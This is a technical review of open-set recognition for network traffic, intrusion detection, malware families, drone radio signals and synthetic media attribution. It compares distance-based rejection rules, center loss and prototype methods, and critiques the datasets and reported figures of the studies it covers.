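Once experts have labelled a few flows of a new attack, the task changes from rejecting it as unknown to learning it from those few examples. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) studied this task with triplet loss in *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*. They trained on 10,000 benign flows and between 10 and 160 flows of each attack class, sampling mini-batches so that all classes appeared about equally often. They computed the loss over every valid triplet in each mini-batch and gave each new flow the majority label among its nearest training embeddings.

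The table compares this method with the same nearest-neighbour rule applied to the raw flow features. It gives macro-F1 over 12 classes for Lycos2017 and 5 for CICIDS2017, averaged over ten training samples.

| Labelled flows per attack class | Lycos2017: triplet embedding | Lycos2017: raw features | CICIDS2017: triplet embedding | CICIDS2017: raw features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
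| 40 | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 160 | 0.845 | 0.817 | 0.904 | 0.902 |

The learned embedding added one to three points on Lycos2017 and almost nothing on CICIDS2017. The paper also compares an ordinary neural network, but that network's CICIDS2017 scores are identical at every sample size, which looks like a copying error.

Using ten flows per attack class to separate attacks from benign traffic on Lycos2017 gave a false-positive rate of 0.15%, compared with 2.0% for an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic. With 160 flows per class, the rate rose to 0.58%. Attacks made up 1% of the reference set in the first case and 15% in the second, which probably explains the rise, because a benign flow was more likely to have attacks among its neighbours.

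Every attack in these tests had labelled examples, so the results don't show how well the methods reject unknown attacks. Wilkie and colleagues left out Heartbleed and SQL injection, the two classes they had tested CLAD and CLOSR on, because those classes have too few flows.

### Unknown websites, videos and applications

Traffic fingerprinting is inferring which website, video or voice command produced some encrypted traffic. Dahanayaka, Ginige and colleagues (2023) tested rejection rules on five fingerprinting datasets in *Robust open-set classification for encrypted traffic fingerprinting*. They trained their networks with ordinary softmax, so the comparison shows what distance rules achieve without a clustering loss.

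Two datasets contain visits to websites over Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, and come with their own unknown websites. For the others, Dahanayaka and colleagues treated 40% of the classes as known and the rest as unknown, and averaged over five or ten random choices. The class centres are the same mean logit vectors that OpenMax uses. One rule uses the distance $d_p$ to the centre of the predicted class. Another divides it by the distances to neighbouring classes:

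$$D = \frac{d_p}{\sum_{i \ne p} d_i}$$

In the toy embedding with class centres at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), a video flow at (4, 1) has $D$ = 0.11. Unknown flows at the origin and at (12, 6) have $D$ = 0.41 and $D$ = 0.36, so a threshold of 0.2 rejects both.

Each cell below gives the share of known examples that the classifier accepted and labelled correctly, followed by the share of unknown examples that it rejected.

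| Dataset | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | Distance $d_p$ | Relative distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 websites (AWF) | 87.4% / 88.2% | 87.3% / 87.9% | 89.4% / 85.4% | 98.0% / 89.2% |
| 95 websites (DF) | 90.7% / 84.7% | 88.6% / 84.0% | 88.5% / 84.0% | 97.8% / 87.2% |
| YouTube videos | 89.4% / 89.4% | 92.2% / 90.9% | 91.6% / 87.8% | 94.5% / 86.9% |
| Netflix videos | 85.4% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 82.7% | 85.4% / 84.7% | 95.4% / 87.8% |
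| Google Home voice commands | 87.0% / 62.4% | 86.9% / 58.9% | 85.6% / 65.9% | 97.3% / 74.5% |

Plain distance clearly beat softmax only on the Netflix videos, with a smaller gain on voice commands. Sharma and colleagues found a much larger advantage, possibly because they measured distance in the embedding rather than in the logits.

Relative distance looks much better, but its figures for known traffic are suspicious. Dahanayaka and colleagues set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the distances of known validation examples, so the rule should reject about one known example in ten. Plain distance lowered accuracy on the AWF websites from 98.1% to 89.4%, as expected, but relative distance left it at 98.0%. On voice commands, relative distance had an accuracy of 97.33%, exactly the same as the classifier without rejection. Either the thresholds were looser than described, or the figures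 for known traffic leave out wrongly rejected examples. Relative distance could still be better at rejecting unknown voice commands.

Regularisation also helped. Raising the dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off during training, improved the F1 score by 3% to 35% across three datasets and four existing methods. For the Netflix videos, softmax rejected 79% of unknown examples instead of 72%, while accuracy on known classes barely changed. The rejection rates varied by seven to nine points depending on which videos were chosen as unknown, so the exact gain is uncertain.

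Training on background samples was unreliable. It rejected 97% of unknown websites in the DF dataset but only 25% to 47% of unknown examples in the other four.

In *Facing Unknown*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) report one of the few ablations of a clustering objective on traffic. They pre-trained a transformer with a contrastive loss, using the application labels to form the pairs. The transformer's input is bytes from a flow's first six packets plus the lengths of 128 packets. They then picked flows near the edge of each class, trained a generator to imitate them, and used the generated flows as artificial unknown examples for a softmax classifier.

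They held out 20% of the classes in each of three collections. On CrossPlatform, which covers 215 mobile apps, the full system reached an open-world macro-F1 of 94.6%, compared with 91.6% without contrastive pre-training. Removing pre-training barely changed accuracy on known apps but lowered their macro-F1 by 3.9 points, more than the 3.0 points lost in the open-world test. Pre-training may therefore have helped mainly by improving the classification of rare known apps.

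The same pre-trained network scored 92.4% with a simple softmax threshold and 92.3% with OpenMax, so the generated flows added about two points. Li and colleagues also describe calibrating the threshold with a sample of open-world flows, which gives the system some information about unknown traffic.

*UDFS* (Xian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses class centres throughout. It reduces a website visit to a sequence of flows, each described only by the bytes sent and received, and a transformer turns the sequence into a 128-dimensional embedding. The loss is a softmax over negative distances to the class means of the mini-batch, with no separate center-loss term to keep the clusters compact.

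The rejection threshold differs by class:

$$\theta_c = \theta_c^{\text{base}}\,\big(1 - \alpha \tanh z_c\big)$$

The base threshold is a percentile of the distances of the class's training examples. The number $z_c$ is how many standard deviations the class's ratio of spread to separation lies above average. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, a class with $z_c = 1$ would have its threshold cut by 15%. The lower threshold lets in fewer unknown inputs where classes overlap, but it also rejects more known examples of the classes that are hardest to recognise.

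With 20 known websites and about 10,000 unknown ones, the method reached a macro-F1 of 85.6%, against 58.3% for AppScanner, a 2016 method based on packet-size statistics. The second test used ten known GitHub repositories and 90 unknown ones. Macro-F1 was 98.0% when only known repositories appeared but fell to 54.9% when unknown ones were included. Precision averaged 45%, so typically more than half the visits labelled as a given repository belonged elsewhere.

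Xian and colleagues report no results without the prototype loss or with a single threshold, so they cannot tell which part helped. Their only open-world baselines, AppScanner and FlowPrint, were already weak at labelling the known repositories.

*M3S-UPD* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary softmax classifier and trains it further on unlabelled traffic. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings of this traffic, and the system compares each cluster with the centres of the known classes. If a cluster lies close to a centre and the classifier confidently predicts that class for a flow, the system adds the flow to the training data. If the cluster lies far from every centre and the classifier's confidence for a flow is among the lowest, the system reports the flow as unknown.

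With three known and five unknown types of Tor traffic from the ISCXTor collection, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 81.9% for the best baseline. With five known and three unknown types, it was 84.6%, compared with 77.9%. However, the unlabelled traffic contained the unknown classes, so the system could adapt to them before reporting them, and the baselines had no comparable step.

The choice of known classes also greatly affects the results. In a variant where experts labelled the rejected flows, Yuan and colleagues recognised more than 99% of file-sharing traffic when it was a known class, but only 60% when it started as an unknown class and three classes were known.

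*TAO-Net* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) computes its rejection score without class centres, by adding two quantities. The first is the size of the embedding's component in directions where known traffic hardly varies, found by principal component analysis. This relies on a compact embedding leaving some dimensions unused. The second is how much the representation changes from layer to layer, which tends to be less for known inputs.

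A transformer then labels the accepted traffic, and a large language model proposes an application name for the rest. The system reached a macro-precision of 96.8% to 97.7% on three collections, compared with 44.7% to 86.3% for earlier methods. These figures cover rejection and naming together, so they don't show how many unknown inputs would be rejected using the score alone.

### Errors in CICIDS2017

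Some of the attack results come from flawed data. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced one problem in CICIDS2017 to the tool that cut the recorded packets into flows. A TCP connection closes with several packets, the first of which carries a FIN flag. The tool ended the flow at that first flag, so the remaining packets became a second, tiny flow, which could receive the attack's label. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data.

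Closing fragments of this kind look much the same after an attack as after an ordinary web page. Center loss would pull these nearly identical fragments towards different class centres. If the attack is held out as an unknown class, its fragments count as unknown, but no distance rule could reject them without also rejecting the benign traffic they resemble.

Other errors affect the features. Nguyen and colleagues replaced infinite values with $10^{10}$ and negative values with 0, then took logarithms to bring everything into the range from 0 to 1. This lets training run but does not recover the correct values. The same institute produced CICDDoS2019 with the same flow tool, so that dataset may share some of these problems.

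Lycos2017 is a corrected version of CICIDS2017 made from the same recordings, but the processing changes the data considerably. In the experiments by Wilkie and colleagues, CICIDS2017 has 14,427 flows from a denial-of-service tool called Hulk, while Lycos2017 has 158,988. A detector that scores higher on one version is therefore not necessarily better than a detector tested on the other.

### Random splits and repeated recordings

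Even with correct labels, a test can be too easy if its flows closely resemble those in the training data. Sharma and colleagues measured this effect on two public collections. The first contains 75 recordings of 15 applications on a commercial 5G network, with one application per recording. The second, CESNET-QUIC22, contains four weeks of traffic from the Czech research network, from which they sampled 201,600 flows in 18 categories. They divided the flows in several ways, trained the same model on each division, and compared it with AppScanner on the same divisions. The table gives macro-F1.

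| What the test data contain | 5G: network | 5G: AppScanner | CESNET: network | CESNET: AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flows | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Recordings (5G) or days (CESNET) absent from training | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| The latest flows | 0.433 | 0.255 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| Servers absent from training | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

On the 5G data, a decision tree given only the recording each flow came from scored 0.983 under the random split and 0 when whole recordings were held out. The neural network could apparently use the same information through traits shared by flows from one recording. On the research network, flows were already mixed across users and days, so holding out days made no difference, and neither did holding out clients. Only holding out servers lowered the score, by 0.192.

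Part of the drop on the 5G data comes from applications that are missing from training, in addition to the effect of new recordings. Some applications have only one or two recordings, so holding out a recording can remove the whole application from training. In one split, the game Roblox appeared only in the test data, while Zepeto, the other application in its category, appeared in training. The choice of model also matters. Boosted decision trees using 13 summary statistics still scored 0.849 when the neural networks scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

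Sharma and colleagues recommend training a simple decision tree on each identifier alone, such as the server address or recording, before training any other model, and choosing the train-test split under which all these trees score at about chance. This rule has a limit on the research network, where the labels come from the server names that clients send unencrypted. A tree using only those names scored 0.967 under most splits and 0.791 even on unseen servers.

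When traffic is recorded can have an equally large effect. In the experiments of Xian and colleagues, ET-BERT, a transformer that reads raw packet bytes, recognised ten GitHub repositories with a macro-F1 of 99.7%. On visits to the same repositories recorded at another time, it scored 8.6%, about chance. The method Xian and colleagues propose fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%, possibly because the total number of bytes in a flow changes less than their contents.

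### Which open-set results could change

Random splits can inflate a rejection result in two ways. Known test flows lie unusually close to the training flows, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them can be very tight. Also, if each recording contains one application, every unknown application comes from a new recording, while the known test flows come from recordings also used in training. A high rejection score may then indicate a new recording rather than a new application.

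The studies differ in how exposed they are:

| Study | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | CICDDoS2019 changes the network as well as the attacks, and both collections may contain flow errors |
| Wilkie and colleagues | A random half of each class is used for testing, so training and test flows come from the same attack sessions |
| Li and colleagues | The split is by random flow, and one collection, USTC-TFC, takes its benign traffic from a simulator and its malware from real networks |
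| Yuan and colleagues | ISCXTor has 85 recordings for eight traffic types, and the paper describes no separation by recording |
| Wang and colleagues | ISCXVPN and ISCXTor share their non-Tor traffic, so good results on both are weaker confirmation than they seem |

CLAD and CLOSR face the same risk as the few-shot experiments because their known attacks are also split at random. Li and colleagues found that removing packet bytes lowered open-world macro-F1 by 2.8 points, while removing packet lengths lowered it by 1.3. Properly encrypted bytes look random, so the gain from including them may come from unencrypted parts of the connection setup or from details specific to one recording.

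The fingerprinting results of Dahanayaka and colleagues are probably less exposed to data leakage and to differences in recording conditions. Each example is a complete website visit, video stream or voice command, so parts of one example cannot end up in both the training and test sets. For videos and voice commands, the known and unknown classes also come from the same collection, so they are harder to tell apart by recording conditions alone.

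A direct check would be to record known applications again and count how many of the new flows the rejection rule wrongly marks as unknown. Xian and colleagues came closest by recording known websites a second time, but they used those recordings to test the labels, not the rejection rule.

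## Results on malware, radio signals and synthetic media

The traffic studies rarely show how much a clustering loss contributes to rejecting unknown classes. Malware research offers a cleaner comparison. Analysts sort malware into families, groups of programs that share code or behaviour. New families keep appearing, so a family classifier, like a traffic classifier, encounters classes it was not trained on. Radio monitoring and the tracing of synthetic speech and images pose the same problem.

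### CADE's loss and distance rule

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a detector that runs beside an existing classifier and reports samples from classes the classifier has never seen. Its network is an autoencoder with an added contrastive term:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\, m - d_{ij})^2\Big]$$

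The first term trains the network to reconstruct the input $x$ from its embedding. The second is the pair loss of Hadsell and colleagues, where $m$ is the margin, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if the two samples belong to the same family and 1 otherwise. It pulls embeddings of the same family together, much as center loss does.

After training, CADE takes the mean embedding of each family as its class centre and measures the distance $d_{c,j}$ from that centre to each training sample. It then computes the median distance $\tilde d_c$ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which describes how far distances typically stray from that median:

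$$\mathrm{MAD}_c = b \cdot \operatorname{median}_j \lvert d_{c,j} - \tilde d_c \rvert, \qquad A(x) = \min_c \frac{\lvert d_c(x) - \tilde d_c \rvert}{\mathrm{MAD}_c}$$

The constant $b$ is conventionally 1.4826, which makes the MAD equal the standard deviation for a normal distribution. CADE reports a sample as unknown if $A(x)$ exceeds 3.5.

Suppose the training samples of a family lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 units from their centre. The median is 1.0, the median deviation from it is 0.1, and the MAD is 0.148. CADE then accepts distances up to 1 + 3.5 × 0.148 = 1.52. If the last sample were mislabelled and lay 10 units away, the limit would still be 1.52. *MDENet* (2023), another malware detector that uses distance to a class centre, sets its limit at the largest training distance, which would rise from 1.6 to 10.

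Because CADE's formula takes an absolute value, even a sample exactly at the centre gets a score of 6.7 in this example and counts as unknown. This is probably rare, since embeddings with several dimensions seldom lie very close to their centre.

### What CADE achieved

The Android test used 3,317 samples from eight malware families in Drebin, a public collection. Yang and colleagues left out each family in turn and split the others by date, so that the training samples were older than the test samples. They ran a similar test on network flows from IDS2018, using benign traffic and three attacks, and left out each attack in turn.

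They compared CADE with Transcend and with the same autoencoder without the contrastive term. Transcend is an earlier system that compares how unusual a sample is for a class with how unusual that class's training samples are. The table gives averages over the left-out classes, with the unknown class as the positive class.

| Method | Android: precision | Android: recall | Android: F1 | IDS2018: precision | IDS2018: recall | IDS2018: F1 |
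|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without contrastive term | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Adding the contrastive term raised F1 by more than 20 points on both datasets, with the network size and the distance rule unchanged. This is among the clearest evidence that clustering by class helps rejection. However, the gain may come from using the family labels, which the plain autoencoder ignores, and not from this particular loss. Yang and colleagues did not test centre distances in the embedding of an ordinary softmax classifier, which also uses the labels.

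Transcend's results on IDS2018 were very uneven. Its average recall was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what two complete successes and one complete failure would give. CADE was much more consistent, although its input included the destination port, which can reveal some attacks.

The F1 scores are also optimistic. Yang and colleagues ranked the samples by distance to the nearest class centre, simulated an analyst working down the list, and reported the highest F1 reached along the way. Finding that point requires the true labels, so the scores measure the quality of the ranking and are only weak evidence of how well the threshold of 3.5 works.

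Unknown samples were also common in these tests. Based on the split that Yang and colleagues describe, the left-out Android family made up between about a sixth and two-thirds of the test samples. If one sample in five is unknown, a detector with 96% precision and recall wrongly rejects 1% of known samples. If only one sample in a thousand were unknown, the same detector's precision would be about 9%.

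Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic test with the security company Blue Hexagon. They trained on Windows malware collected up to 10 January 2020 and tested on samples from the following month, which included more than 150 families not seen in training.

| Known families | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
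| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

Recall fell as the number of known families grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to new variants of known families, some of which lay further from their class centres than the unseen families did. Transcend reached an F1 of 0.76 with 15 known families. Yang and colleagues could not find a suitable dataset for testing more known families.

CADE also uses distance to show an analyst why it rejected a sample. It searches for a small set of features that, when copied from a typical known sample, bring the embedding closer to the nearest class centre. For FakeDoc, an Android family that secretly signs users up to paid text-message services, it selected many features related to text messages. Copying the selected features, about 45 of 1,340 on average for the Android data, cut the mean distance from 5.4 to 0.07 and brought 98% of the samples within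 the accepted region. For an IDS2018 attack, copying brought only 1.4% of the samples within the region. Yang and colleagues left deliberate evasion to future work, noting that altered malware must still run.

### Challenges to CADE

*Transcending Transcend* (2020) criticises Yang and colleagues' use of Transcend because they measured how unusual a sample was by its softmax probability, which the paper calls an arbitrary choice, and left out Transcend's own procedure for setting thresholds. The choice of measure is probably the more serious problem, because the reported F1 scores come from the best point in a ranking and do not depend much on a threshold. A Transcend baseline built on softmax confidence has the weakness that CADE was designed to avoid.

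Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on changes within known classes. A classifier that separated malware from benign apps had an F1 of 0.99 on its Drebin training data but 0.70 on Marvin, a slightly newer collection. After they labelled 150 Marvin samples picked by CADE and retrained the classifier, its F1 rose to 0.92, compared with 0.76 when Transcend picked the 150 samples.

Later evidence on this use is much less favourable. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tested whether rejection scores identify a malware detector's mistakes as apps change over time. CADE's distance score had an AUROC of 0.55 at the start of the test period and 0.52 at the end, barely better than chance. The AUROC for DeepDrebin, a plain neural network, fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

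This result is consistent with CADE's success with unseen families, because detecting a classifier's mistakes is a different task from detecting new families. "Malware" and "benign" each cover many unlike programs, so a single centre per class represents them poorly, and a misclassified app may not lie far from either centre. CADE also learns its distances separately from the classifier it monitors, so it may miss the causes of that classifier's errors.

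### Function-call graphs

A function-call graph has a node for each function in a program and an edge for each call from one function to another. In *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested centre distances on such graphs under stricter conditions than most studies. They removed duplicate and conflicting graphs, left out five families in turn, trained each network from three random starts and set the threshold using only known samples.

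Their encoder turns each graph into an embedding of 64 numbers. To test whether communities, groups of functions that mostly call one another, would help to reject unknown families, they added eight numbers describing communities to the embedding. They first subtracted from these eight numbers what general measurements of the graph could predict. A control version added eight general measurements, such as size and density, instead.

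| Rejection score | AUROC | Known samples rejected when 95% of unknown ones are caught | Area under the OSCR curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.601 | 72% | 0.284 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.615 | 71% | 0.282 |
| Energy | 0.607 | 77% | 0.256 |
| Centre distance, general measurements added | 0.520 | 89% | 0.181 |
| Centre distance, community numbers added | 0.532 | 92% | 0.173 |

Softmax entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many families, had the best AUROC, though it was still poor. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known samples, centre distance with the community numbers rejected only 4.48% of unknown samples, slightly less than the 5.07% of known samples it rejected.

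A somewhat stricter threshold would not have fixed this, because the accepted unknown samples were well inside the limit, by 1.09 units on average. The score also tended to be lower for larger programs, with a correlation of about −0.4, so it partly measured size. The effect of the community numbers varied by family. Compared with the control, they raised AUROC by 0.113 for the winwebsec family and lowered it by 0.077 for WannaCry.

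These results provide little evidence about center loss, because Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder with ordinary class-weighted softmax loss and used nothing to pull each family's samples together. The encoder also classified the known families poorly, with a macro-F1 of 0.25, so distances to their centres cannot mean much. It may have done poorly because its input was only the pattern of calls, not what the functions do.

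Adding eight graph measurements to the embedding may have worsened the result. Zhu and colleagues scaled them to carry about as much weight in the distance as the whole 64-number embedding. Their results table has no row for distance in the embedding alone, so the poor result cannot be attributed to centre distance itself. They recommend repeating the test with a stronger encoder, trained with a contrastive loss or a loss designed for rejection.

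### Unseen drones

Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, used center loss directly to recognise drones by their radio signals. Their dataset covers 18 known and 6 unknown types of drone. The encoder reads a spectrogram, an image of how a signal's strength at each frequency changes over time. Its loss is a weighted sum of center loss (0.5), a term that separates the classes (0.3) and softmax loss (0.2).

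The rejection rule fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each class and computes the Mahalanobis distance. Each class $k$ has its own threshold:

$$\tau_k = \text{mean distance} + 3 \times \text{standard deviation of the distances}$$

Liu and colleagues describe this as a 99.7% boundary. That figure excludes both tails of a normal distribution, but the method rejects only large distances, so the boundary would accept 99.87% of known signals if the distances were normally distributed. Whatever the distribution, at least 90% of the distances used to set the threshold must fall below it.

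The paper reports that the system rejected the unknown drones. The evidence is a confusion matrix plot for one fixed split, with no rejection rate or AUROC, and the paper includes no version trained without center loss. It also does not describe keeping training and test recordings separate, so differences in recording conditions may have made the unknown drones easier to spot.

The system then groups rejected signals into candidate new types. In the results, 92% of the signals fell in a group dominated by their own type, but two drone types were each split across two groups. Liu and colleagues think one of these drones sends different signals when hovering, recording and navigating. If such a drone were a known class, center loss would force these signals towards a single centre, and a mean and covariance matrix would describe them badly.

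When Liu and colleagues added the new types to the classifier by training it on those types alone, its accuracy on the old types fell to 0%. Including five stored examples of each old type in the training data kept that accuracy at 100%.

### Unseen speech generators

Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026) tried to identify which text-to-speech system had produced a recording in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*. They grouped closely related systems into families, which left 44 known classes and 11 unknown ones. The unknown systems were newer additions to the collection, so the test simulates the arrival of new generators.

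Each class has several prototypes instead of one centre, and the network compares them with patches of the spectrogram. Alongside softmax loss, one term pulls each recording towards the best-matching prototype of its own class, and another pushes it away from the best-matching prototype of any other class. For a squared distance $d^2$, the similarity is

$$s = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

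with a tiny constant $\epsilon$. Rejecting recordings whose highest similarity is low is the counterpart of using distance to the nearest centre. In preliminary experiments, Negroni and colleagues found that this worked much worse than the margin between the most similar class and the runner-up, where a small margin means rejection.

A recording with squared distances of 0.1 and 4 to its two closest classes has similarities of 2.40 and 0.22, so its margin is 2.17. At squared distances of 100 and 110, both similarities are about 0.01 and the margin is close to zero. The rule therefore rejects recordings that are far from every prototype, which Class Anchor Clustering's score can fail to do. It also rejects a recording halfway between two classes, even if the recording belongs to one of them.

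Doubling the number of prototypes improved the labels and worsened rejection:

| Prototypes per class | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Unknown recordings accepted at 95% known acceptance | Unknown recordings rejected at the validation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.27% | 0.898 | 29.6% | 68.8% |
| 6 | 99.65% | 0.838 | 32.4% | 67.2% |

Negroni and colleagues suggest that extra prototypes widen the region that counts as known, so an unseen generator is more likely to match one of them. AUROC fell by six points, but rejection at the threshold fell by less than two. The comparison covers one network of each size, with no repeated runs, so the result is tentative.

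The rejection rate depended far more on the choice of unknown generator than on the number of prototypes. The network with three prototypes rejected 94% of recordings from MiniCPM-o-2.6 but only 2.4% of those from Veena. It labelled 99.7% of the Veena recordings as Orpheus, a known system built on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama language model as Veena. Without Veena, the average rejection rate would be 75%.

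### Unseen image generators

*Proto-LeakNet* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) reports perfect rejection of images from unseen generators, but in a test that no deployed system could reproduce. Its classifier assigns synthetic portraits to one of ten known image generators. It encodes each portrait with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adds noise at three levels, because generators may leave traces that show up in this representation. An attention module weights and combines the three resulting embeddings. Each generator has four prototypes, and the training loss is a softmax over distances to them, with no separate compactness term.

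The rejection rule discards the prototypes. It places a small Gaussian bump on each known embedding, adds the bumps up to estimate how densely known images fill each part of the embedding, and rejects images in sparse regions. Giusti and colleagues tested it on ten other generators in three ways:

| Attention module | AUROC | Unknown images accepted at 95% known acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Off for all images | 0.572 | 91% |
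| On for all images | 0.566 | 92% |
| On for known images, off for unknown ones | 1.000 | 0% |

In the last row, the network processes known and unknown images differently, so the score can separate them by that difference alone. To do this in practice, a system would need to know in advance which images are unknown. Giusti and colleagues acknowledge this and call the set-up a diagnostic. But they use its 100% result in their comparison with other methods, and their perfect scores on real photographs and further generators come from the same set-up.

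The figures for the competing methods are doubtful too. One image network has an AUROC of 0.9992 and a false-accept rate of 0.43 at 95% known acceptance. If both figures are fractions and come from the same test, the AUROC can be at most 0.979, because the ROC curve stays at or below 0.95 up to a false-accept rate of 0.43 and so loses at least 0.43 × 0.05 of the area. When all images get the same treatment, Proto-LeakNet's rejection is close to chance.

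### Where distance worked and where it failed

The table sets the studies side by side. The measures differ, so only large gaps mean anything.

| Known classes | What training pulled together | Performance on known classes | Unknown inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Windows malware families (CADE) | Samples of the same family | 96.5% accuracy, from a separate classifier | 80%, at the best point in the ranking |
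| 18 drone types | Signals and their class centre | High, shown only in a plot | High, shown only in a plot |
| 44 speech generators | Recordings and their closest prototype | 99.3% accuracy | 69% |
| 10 image generators | Nothing beyond softmax over distances | 82.6% accuracy | 8% |
| 22 malware families, as call graphs | Nothing beyond softmax | Macro-F1 of 0.25 | 4.5% |

Where rejection worked, the known classes were easy to tell apart and the training loss explicitly pulled each class together. The two clear failures lacked both conditions, so these studies cannot show which one matters more. No study in the table trained the same classifier with and without a loss term that pulls each class together and then measured how well centre distance rejected unknown classes.

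The tests also differ in quality. The drone study gives no rejection rate, and the CADE figure depends on a stopping point chosen using test labels. Zhu and colleagues set their threshold without looking at unknown samples, which makes the test harder. Negroni and colleagues did the same and still rejected most unknown recordings, so strict testing alone does not explain the failures.

Where detection failed, many unknown inputs landed well inside the region that known inputs occupy. This happened with the call graphs and the Veena recordings, and Giusti and colleagues measured a 90% overlap between the density scores of known and unknown images.

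Compact clusters did not ensure good detection of unknown images. On test images, Giusti and colleagues found that the variance between generators was 26 times the variance within them, although some generators, such as Midjourney, still overlapped with their neighbours. By the usual reasoning behind center loss, such an embedding should leave plenty of empty space for unknown images, yet the AUROC for detecting them was 0.57.

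## Whether separating known classes helps to detect unknown ones

The case for center loss in open-set recognition depends on an argument about empty space. An early version is in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018), which proposed a loss meant to gather each known class into a cluster, away from the other classes and from unfamiliar samples. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, still start from the same idea. The argument has four steps:

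1. Training gathers each known class into a tight cluster and keeps the clusters apart.
2. Tight clusters fill only a small part of the embedding space, so most of it stays empty.
3. Unknown inputs land in the empty part.
4. Unknown inputs therefore lie further from every class centre than known inputs do, and a threshold on distance rejects them.

Training can pull each known class into a tight cluster, which leaves empty space between the clusters. Unknown inputs take no part in training, so it is only an assumption that they will land in this space. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether making the clusters tighter or spacing them more widely increases the chance that they do.

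### Tight clusters and neural collapse

Long softmax training already tends to produce such clusters through neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a point and the class centres spread out evenly, as far apart as possible. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) adds that the classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean, and that each input gets the label of the nearest class mean.

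*MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training well past the point of zero training error, although the trend appears earlier.

Uneven class sizes disturb this pattern. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, describe an earlier proof that, in data with two class sizes, the weight vectors of all the small classes merge into one once the imbalance passes a threshold. They prove that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the full pattern, assuming embeddings of length 1 and at least $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. Traffic data are extremely imbalanced, so a classifier trained without this averaging may not separate its rare attack classes at all.

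### Where unknown inputs land

*Beyond the Simplex* (2026) fixes the class centres in the most widely spaced arrangement and proves that the false-accept rate then shrinks exponentially as the embedding dimension grows. The proof assumes that the embeddings of unknown inputs are spread evenly in all directions, which may not hold for real inputs. For example, the CLAD model of Wilkie and colleagues placed attacks left out of training close to the benign centre.

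Li and colleagues also analyse a classifier that reserves weight vectors for classes without any training data. At the minimum of the loss, these spare vectors coincide and are at right angles to those of the known classes. The theorem covers only weight vectors, so it does not show that unknown inputs will be embedded near the spare ones.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studies networks that learn tasks one after another, and proves that under neural collapse with weight decay, the mean embedding of an unfamiliar class moves to the origin. This would help a distance rule detect unknown classes, since the known classes lie away from the origin. However, the result covers only classes on which the network's average output is maximally uncertain. It does not cover an unknown application that the network confuses with video, which is the case in which rejection fails.

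### Removing the metric losses from a traffic classifier

Sharma and colleagues tested the argument on traffic. Their encoder turns a flow into an embedding of 256 numbers. They trained it with a supervised contrastive loss, a pairwise margin term and a term that aligns flows with class prototypes. They left Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now out of training. The test set had 7,509 flows from these three applications and 25,350 flows from known classes.

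They then froze the embedding and applied four rejection rules to it, so that only the rule differed. The table gives means and standard deviations over 15 training runs. The false-accept rate is measured at the point where each rule accepts 95% of known flows.

| Rejection rule | AUROC | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.855 ± 0.058 | 0.559 ± 0.107 |
| Energy | 0.896 ± 0.046 | 0.361 ± 0.118 |
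| Cosine to nearest prototype | 0.929 ± 0.023 | 0.359 ± 0.116 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 ± 0.021 | 0.328 ± 0.104 |

Sharma and colleagues elsewhere quote rates of 61% for softmax and 34% for prototypes, which presumably come from a separate set of runs. They conclude that distance works better than softmax confidence and that the two distance rules are statistically indistinguishable. But energy uses no distances and had the same false-accept rate as the prototype rule, so much of the gain at this threshold may come from avoiding softmax confidence.

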